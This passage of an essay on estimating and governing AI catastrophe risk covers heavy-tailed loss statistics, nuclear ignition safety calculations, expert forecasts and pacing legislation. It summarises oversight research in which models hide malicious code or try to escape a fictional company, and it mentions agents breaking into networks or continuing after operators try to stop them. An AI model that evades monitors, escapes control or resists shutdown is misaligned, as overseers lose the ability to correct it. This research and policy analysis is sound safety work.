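| 10 million or more | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

When a is 1 or less, the average loss is mathematically infinite, because large events don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. Real death tolls can't exceed the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion. With that limit and an a of 0.7, half of all events would kill fewer than about 270 people, but the average toll would be about 79,000. With a limit of ten million, the average would fall to about 10,000. The average therefore depends heavily on the limit, and past accidents provide little evidence of what that limit is.

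*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) restates an analysis that Clauset first published in 2018. He studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and found an a of 0.53 for the 51 that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. (He prints it as 1.53, because statisticians often quote a related exponent that is larger by one.) His model gives a 43 percent chance per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War. The relative peace since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen, because simulated histories with a constant risk of war usually contain a stretch at least as long and as quiet. The peace would have to last about another hundred years to become good evidence.

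Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, put a dollar value on 174 accidents at nuclear facilities, counting each death as $6 million. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, a was about 0.55. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174. Accidents had become rarer, and the median loss had dropped from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, perhaps partly because operators reported more of the small accidents. But the tail had grown heavier. That fits the delayed, larger failure that Cappelen and colleagues fear for AI, though the evidence depends heavily on two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

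Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that *a* was about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data a single breach exposed. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives estimates of *a* for earthquakes, storms and miscellaneous accidents.

| Kind of loss | Measured in | a | Events at least 1,000 times the minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | deaths | 0.51 | 1 in 34 |
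| Wars between states | battle deaths | 0.53 | 1 in 39 |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | dollars | 0.55 | 1 in 45 |
| Storms | deaths | 0.65 | 1 in 89 |
| Data breaches | people affected | 0.7 | 1 in 126 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | deaths | 0.81 | 1 in 269 |

All six exponents are below 1, but they are unreliable for events larger than any on record. On Clauset's curve, about one in 540 of the larger wars would kill a billion people in battle. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) estimates the exponent at about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the years and types of war included, and that small difference changes the figure from one in 380 to one in 4,000. The curve also implies that about one in 1,650 of these wars would kill more people than exist, so it must be wrong at some size beyond the largest recorded war.

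None of the six is clearly the right comparison for AI. Wars are the closest match for harm by people with ill intent, nuclear accidents for failures of complex and tightly coupled systems, and data breaches for flaws in software that many organizations share. None of them closely resembles a misaligned agent. A forecaster who knew the right a would still need to know how often AI causes a loss of at least the minimum size. If AI caused one disaster a year that killed at least 100 people, an a of 0.7 would imply a ten-million-death event about every 3,200 years, and an a of 0.5 would imply one about every 320 years. Nobody has a series of such disasters from which to estimate a or how often they occur.

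Heavy tails weaken the common argument that AI losses will stay small because they have been small so far. If disaster deaths followed a tail with an exponent a of 0.7, there would still be an 85 percent chance that none of a hundred disasters killed at least a million people.

### What a clean record proves

A period without any catastrophe also provides some information. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which is about 5 percent when r times n equals 3. An observer who has seen none in n years can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above

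3 ÷ n per year

The public has had ChatGPT for four years without a global catastrophe. That rules out only rates above 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years, and hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high. It would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate of one in a thousand a year. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which gives a limit of about 3.7 percent a year, still too high to be reassuring.

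Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't give a stronger result, even though people have sent chatbots an enormous number of messages. Suppose they sent a trillion in four years. The limit would then be three catastrophes per trillion messages. At the same pace, people will send another 250 billion next year, so the limit for that year is 0.75 again. If use is growing, the limit is higher still.

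The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Some AI agents in 2026 can break into a company network on their own, which the chatbots of 2022 could not do. The years without a catastrophe before that change are therefore weak evidence about the years after it. This does not show that the risk is large, because a record without catastrophes is equally consistent with a rate of zero.

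### When nobody would be left to record it

The absence of human extinction from the historical record is also an unreliable guide to how likely it is, because people can only observe a history in which they survived, however dangerous that history was.

If a thousand planets all developed the same risky technology, with a 5 percent chance each year that it killed everyone on a given planet, about six would still have inhabitants after a century. Historians on each of those six would find no extinctions in their planet's hundred-year record, apply the formula, and wrongly rule out any annual rate above 3 percent.

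Now suppose the technology is harmless on half of the planets. After a century, historians remain on 500 safe planets and only about three dangerous ones, so nearly all the historians who rule out a high rate are right. Philosophers disagree about how to treat the planets with nobody left on them, and whether survival counts as evidence of safety seems to depend on this. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that in typical cases people can learn from their own survival in the ordinary way.

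The dispute matters much less for smaller losses. A catastrophe that killed ten million people would leave more than 99.8 percent of humanity alive to record it, so a record without losses of that size is weakened as evidence only by ordinary statistical uncertainty.

### Calculating that the air would not burn

To estimate the chance of a rare disaster before one happens, engineers often list the ways a plant could fail, give each step a probability and combine the results. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares such calculations with the nuclear record. In the calculations, losses above $1 billion were almost impossible, but actual losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 and no visible cut-off. Wheatley and colleagues report the analysts' defence that many of these studies covered only normal operation or faults that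 began inside the plant. That defence is fair to the method, but studies limited in this way would not have covered the tsunami at Fukushima.

Theory can do better when one physical process decides the outcome. In the best-known case, Edward Teller alarmed a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 by suggesting that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe the response in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, and they concluded that they needed experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. But when the first bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico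 on July 16, 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if the fuel releases heat faster than the heat escapes, and they compared the same two rates in very hot air.

1. *Energy gained.* When they lacked a measurement, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came into contact, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought at all common.
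2. *Energy lost.* Electrons in a hot gas give off X-rays as nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the gas.
3. *The safety factor.* They divided the losses by the gains. The ratio was very large at lower temperatures and shrank as the air got hotter, but never fell below about 1.6, a value it reached at roughly 100 billion degrees.
4. *Reaching that temperature.* To sustain a reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the fusion products travel that far before they give up their energy. This would have taken something like a hundred million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, whose fireball reached only millions of degrees.
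5. *A further loss.* In a larger volume, radiation would also draw energy from the electrons by colliding with them, a process called Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton.

The report still ended with a call for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to supply the missing measurements. Nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, why the government wanted them. He and others found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the real safety margin was wider.

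Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces a much-repeated probability of vaporizing the earth to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article about a conversation with Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible".

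Bethe was right about the physics, but a physicist in 1945 could reasonably wonder whether the calculation had left something out. In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one type of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

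### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a model failing in a careful, high-stakes experiment. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

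P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the chance of disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the disaster would happen if the argument were flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

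The chance of error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also cite studies finding that hospital staff give the wrong dose in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, despite strong reasons to be careful.

Reviews of particle colliders test the idea in practice. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, some people feared it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves until they consumed the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. One analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per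 year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk of a dangerous strangelet.

The safety argument did contain a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed, since nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected for this with data on when planets form. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that had formed early, but the earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument therefore shows only that the argument has not ruled out the danger.

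Physicists made a three-layered argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Any microscopic black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and the earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the earth than it will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers a possible failure of the one before, but they don't think the review should settle the question.

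No physicist has published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk. If the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in 10,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the total chance of disaster would be about one in ten billion, more than 10^30 times Mangano's figures. His figures measure how unlikely the disaster is if the theory is right, but they provide almost no evidence that the theory is right.

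The formula's obvious weakness is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. A critic could also use the formula to forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument that something is safe can be perfectly certain. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. That answer works less well for AI, because people can describe several ways it could lead to catastrophe, even if each has unproven steps.

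For AI, the formula mainly affects the estimates of people who are very confident. Someone who is 95 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause a global catastrophe, and would otherwise put the chance at 10 percent, should have an overall estimate of one in 200 rather than zero. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone who has an argument that catastrophe is 99 percent likely, but is only 80 percent sure of it and would otherwise say 10 percent, should say about 81 percent. For a person who already thinks the chance is 10 percent, a small allowance for error changes very little.

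### A Compton constant for AI

The physicists of 1946 had one process to assess and two rates to compare, and they could deliberately exaggerate the values they used. AI has no equivalent of the safety factor. Sienicki and Sienicki propose something similar in form, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but they acknowledge that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, so the gap is only a way of organizing questions. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

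Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) want developers to attempt an estimate anyway. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they call the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI the *Compton constant*. The paper gives Compton's own figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in Buck's article.

To begin measuring the constant, the researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is deceiving it or trying to escape. In one, the opponent hides a malicious function in a computer program and the overseer must find it. In another, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape, and a third model narrates and decides whether it succeeded. The researchers rated the models on Elo, the chess rating system, and worked out how success depends on the gap in general ability. They calculated how often oversight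 would work against an opponent 400 points stronger, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9 percent. They allowed the overseer to work through intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge must decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players must find a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
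| Finding hidden code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks. In the other three games, oversight fails 86 to 91 percent of the time. According to The Guardian (2025), Tegmark said he had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and urged companies to calculate the constant for their own systems.

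The proposal is more useful than the number. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified, that they told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and that real steps of oversight may depend on one another. A failure in one of these games is also very different from losing control of a real system, which might face several safeguards at once. The 1946 report was convincing because it chose assumptions that would overstate the danger wherever there was doubt, and still found a margin of safety. Nobody knows whether the games exaggerate or understate the danger, so they provide neither an upper nor a lower limit.

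Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if the same risk recurs. If the chance of losing control is p each time, and a new occasion comes every τ years, the chance of still having control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If people take the risk once a year, the chance of losing control reaches 50 percent in about 6.6 years when p is 10 percent, and in about 69 years when p is 1 percent. Taking the risk half as often doubles these times, so how often people take it matters as well as how large it is.

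This formula can mislead when p reflects uncertainty about the true risk. Suppose an expert says 10 percent because they think p is equally likely to be 20 percent or zero. Putting 10 percent into the formula gives a 12 percent chance of keeping control through 20 occasions. The expert's actual view implies a 51 percent chance, because it includes a 50 percent chance that there is no risk at all.

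### Asking people to judge

Narayanan and Kapoor base their idea of a speculative risk on that difference. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the example of an asteroid called 2024 YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, and the 2 percent came from imprecise measurements. More observations soon ruled out an impact. An analyst who gives a 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade can't settle the question now with more observations, because the outcome depends on events and decisions that haven't happened.

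Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, because research may show there was never any danger. They don't attach probabilities to their own predictions about AI.

The distinction is useful but only partly fits AI. Researchers can investigate, as a question of fact, whether a particular training method produces models that resist correction. But whether a company releases such a model, or a group uses one to make a pathogen, depends on choices nobody has made yet, as nuclear war does. The astronomers also knew what to measure and when they would have the answer. Until then, 2 percent was the right figure for anyone who had to act.

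*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough judgement. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to get probabilities from experts who disagree. This is a good reason to ask experts, but their estimates depend greatly on which experts are asked and how.

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post brought such estimates to millions of people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. These estimates come from people who chose to speak, and they don't all mean the same loss by "catastrophe".

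Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median chance they gave for AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 percent. When the question specified that this outcome would result from a failure to control AI, the median was 10 percent, even though an event can't be less probable than one specific way it could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent, but a change of wording that can double the median suggests that many respondents didn't hold their estimates firmly.

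Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts, some of them on AI, and paid them to discuss threats to humanity for several months. The table shows their median estimates for AI by 2100. At today's population, the event in the first row would kill about 830 million people, not far from Gates's figure.

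| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | about 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The discussion did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement. The experts knew more about AI, but people may also enter the field because they are worried about it. The superforecasters had better records, but these came from questions that resolved within months or a few years, usually about events with some precedent. Nobody can score either group's forecasts of extinction. Even if a hundred equally dangerous technologies came along, the superforecasters' estimate would imply about 0.4 extinctions and the experts' about three.

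Their predictions of AI progress are easier to check. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models reached that standard in July 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of more recent forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

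Todd's comparison tests forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue, not forecasts of catastrophe. People who foresee rapid progress may still misjudge how models will behave, or how well governments and companies will respond. But a forecast of catastrophe can depend on a forecast of progress. If a superforecaster gave a low estimate of the risk in 2022 because powerful AI seemed many decades away, that reason is now much weaker. If the estimate was low because the forecaster expected people to notice the danger and deal with it, the errors about progress weaken it only to the extent that faster progress leaves people less time.

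## Deciding what to do while the answer is unsettled

Legislators and companies have to act before superforecasters and AI experts settle their disagreement about the danger. They could treat a risk on the scale of a shipwreck as a possible global catastrophe, or do the reverse, and people can die from either mistake.

### What each mistake would cost

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear plants, and its power companies burned more coal to replace part of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, though few of the victims' families could have known that a safety policy had contributed.

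The known harms from restricting AI are smaller so far. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Longer delays could do much more harm. If AI could help chemists find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, getting the drug six months late would mean 5,000 more deaths.

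Underreacting could kill ten million people or cost $10 trillion, about a twelfth of what the world produces in a year, and a government may learn of that mistake only when the catastrophe happens. If it overreacts by imposing a ban, it can lift the ban when it learns more, though it can't bring back anyone who died because of the delay.

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion a year. If AI can cause a global catastrophe, there is a 10 percent chance each year of a $10 trillion loss, and the measure halves that chance, saving $500 billion a year on average. If AI can't cause one, the measure saves nothing. The measure is worth its cost to anyone who thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that AI can cause a catastrophe (100 ÷ 500). But if the yearly chance of the loss were 1 percent instead of 10, the measure would save only $50 billion a year, and it wouldn't be worth its cost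 even to someone certain that AI can cause a catastrophe.

### Trial and error, and ruin

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people usually overlook those harmed by caution. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticized "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm.

1. The same thing usually brings both safety and danger, and nobody can fully predict the mixture. Jogging, for example, raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.
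2. Small trials reveal dangers while they are still small enough to correct.
3. Successful trials also produce knowledge and wealth, which help people survive dangers that nobody foresaw.
4. Forbidding trials therefore prevents some harm but also takes away a source of safety.

Wildavsky thought prevention made sense where people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Elsewhere, he thought they should mostly build up their ability to recover.

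Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues defended a strict but narrow form of caution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply it only to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can reverse. If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance of at least one ruinous event in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A yearly chance of 0.1 percent becomes about 9.5 percent over a century, and 1 percent becomes about 63 percent.

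Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that adds 20 percent to the stake 99 times in 100 and loses all of it the other time. The average gain is 18.8 percent a round. If many gamblers each play 100 rounds, their average wealth at the end is about 30 million times what they started with, but 63 percent of them have nothing. Humanity resembles a single gambler, because another civilization's good luck can't make up for our extinction.

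Wildavsky's argument for trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can tell what went wrong. A company can meet both conditions by letting an AI agent handle small refunds before letting it handle payroll. An engineered pathogen can't be tested this way, because even a small release could spread too far to be corrected.

Taleb and colleagues have difficulty telling real ruin risks from imagined ones. They classed genetically modified crops as a ruin risk, but not nuclear power on a limited scale, because they thought its damage would stay local. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed about two decades of evidence and found no sign that the modified crops on sale were worse for human health than ordinary ones. Taleb and colleagues could fairly answer that 20 years without observed harm rule out only a yearly risk above 15 percent. But that answer applies to almost any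 technology, so a clean record could never show that one is safe. People who claim a ruin risk should therefore have to describe how the harm would reach everyone and why nothing would stop it. How the harm would spread is fairly easy to describe for engineered pathogens, but several steps in the case for misaligned AI are still unproven.

Strictly, the formula applies only to existential catastrophes. Nearly everyone would survive a disaster that killed ten million people, and for smaller losses like that, weighing harms against benefits in the usual way still works. The formula also assumes that the risk never changes. If a yearly risk of 1 percent halved every ten years, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 18 percent. The possibility that risk will fall over time is probably the best argument for slowing a dangerous technology down, but it holds only if someone uses the extra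 time to make the technology safer.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan largely side with Wildavsky in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI changes the job market slowly, citing ordinary economic growth and unemployment below five percent. But Thompson thought AI's dangers were abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers don't expect. He concluded that governments might need "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling some products.

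Since Thompson hadn't defined the word, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

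An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. A law requiring a license for each advanced model would have the first two marks but not the third, because a legislature would have debated and passed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked partly because the materials for a bomb are hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Even then,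 one discovery that made training much cheaper could make these restrictions ineffective.

They also give examples of restrictions that look mistaken in hindsight. The US government once treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

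Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Security researchers also built *fuzzers*, programs that find flaws by bombarding software with unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale that people can't match, and they are free to everyone, but they have helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds able for a time to bring down major shopping sites, and that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

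The essay makes a strong case that restriction can't be the main defence, but the case has two gaps. The history of fuzzers may be too comforting, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while the agents in AISI's Zero Energy test found their own way through a whole network. The essay is also mainly about misuse. Resilient hospitals and power grids would limit the damage from a misaligned system, but they wouldn't stop a company from building one.

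A delay of even a few months can also help defenders who have a specific job to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own vulnerable cryptography. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

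### The proposals to set a pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he would also let the government block training or releases.

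The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. It would have little effect now but a large one later. If a company needs 180 days to develop a model, a 90-day wait would cut its output from about 2 generations a year to 1.4. If AI shortened development to 10 days, the same wait would cut output from about 36 generations a year to fewer than 4. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

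Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which in the fast case would still allow 15 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is some evidence that a well-used delay can make AI safer.

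Employees of the leading companies had asked for less in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they requested US support for an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter had 1,134 signatures at release and later 1,171. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories asked for the ability to slow development later, not for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

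The signatories want governments involved because AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Promises don't solve this, because each company gains by breaking its own. A rule with penalties could, but only for the companies and countries it can be enforced against.

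Congress had three serious AI bills before it in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. An earlier version of that bill, described in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), combined independent audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, and its duties depended on the developer's size.

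Passing any of them will be hard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that a bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono argues for light rules that deal with the main concerns.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 percent of a company's revenue at $50 billion a year and 40 percent at $50 million.

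But a rule can be needed even if a company profits from it, so the charge is more useful for deciding how to draft a law than whether to have one. Exempting small developers would meet much of the objection, but it would leave a gap, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Pacing also has supporters outside the companies that might gain from it. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

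Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability works well for losses on the scale of a shipwreck, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It works badly for a global catastrophe because no company could pay $10 trillion, just as many steamboat owners couldn't pay for a single explosion.

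### Measures for either verdict

People who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree on measures that would be worth having in both cases.

| Measure | If losses stay shipwreck-scale | If a global catastrophe is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies learn from one another's accidents | Regulators get early warnings |
| Outside testing | Buyers learn which products are reliable | Someone other than the maker looks for dangerous abilities |
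| Backups and manual controls | Shorter outages | More people can survive and rebuild |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Protection against attackers with or without AI | A barrier against an engineered pandemic |
| Liability alone | Probably enough for many products | Too late, and nobody could pay |
| Waits between generations of models | Mostly a delay to useful products | Time to find flaws and strengthen defences |
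| Licences and power to block releases | High costs and an advantage for large companies | Possibly the only way to stop a reckless developer |

DNA-synthesis screening is the clearest case. Biologists order custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. This meets Wildavsky's own conditions for prevention, because people can predict the danger and know a remedy. Screening needs upkeep, though. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins, and some screening tools missed many of the new versions. After the makers updated the tools, about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work still got through.

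Backups are valuable even to someone who expects no catastrophe. Jackson argues that in a world of frequent AI accidents, a country that recovers quickly could end up ahead of one that developed advanced AI first, because it would keep more of the benefits.

The measures in the first four rows cost money, and agreeing on them doesn't settle how much to spend. Incident reporting costs less than licensing, so the low threshold in SB 53 makes sense for requiring reports but would be too low for blocking a model.

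### Choosing the evidence in advance

People can agree beforehand on what would change their minds about the measures in the last two rows. They can write down what they will watch for, how much of it would matter, who will measure it and what they will do in response.

The $100 billion measure is worth its cost above a probability of 20 percent. Suppose a legislature starts at 10 percent and then sees two unrelated near misses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The first would raise its estimate to 18 percent, so it would keep watching. The second would raise the estimate to 31 percent, so it would adopt the measure. If the members agree on this plan before either event, a frightening week can't push them into acting too early, and an industry can't easily persuade them to ignore the second near miss.

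*Coordinated Pausing* applies the idea to AI companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have taken adequate precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on what "sufficiently" means, which a company has to decide in advance.

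A government could attach its own decisions to the kinds of observation that would favour one hypothesis over the other. These examples are invented.

| Observation | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|
| Agents keep running after their operators try to stop them | Suspend similar agents until an outside evaluator confirms a repair |
| A small group uses AI to complete a weapons step that once required a state | Restrict access to models with that ability |
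| For three years, technical barriers stop every serious failure inside the organization where it began, while use grows | Let the licensing law expire |

The expiry date in the last row matters as much as the other rows because it would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that emergency powers over AI would become permanent.

A trigger also has to allow for slow responses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The length of task that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so it would double about five times in those 18 months. A regulator who wanted such rules in force before AI could complete tasks of some dangerous length would have to begin when it could complete tasks about 1/32 as long.

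Anthropic plans to extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, but the company is judging its own work and loses money by waiting. An outside evaluator with a published standard would be more credible. Companies might also stop looking for failures if every report could bring a restriction. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and by usually waiving penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly.

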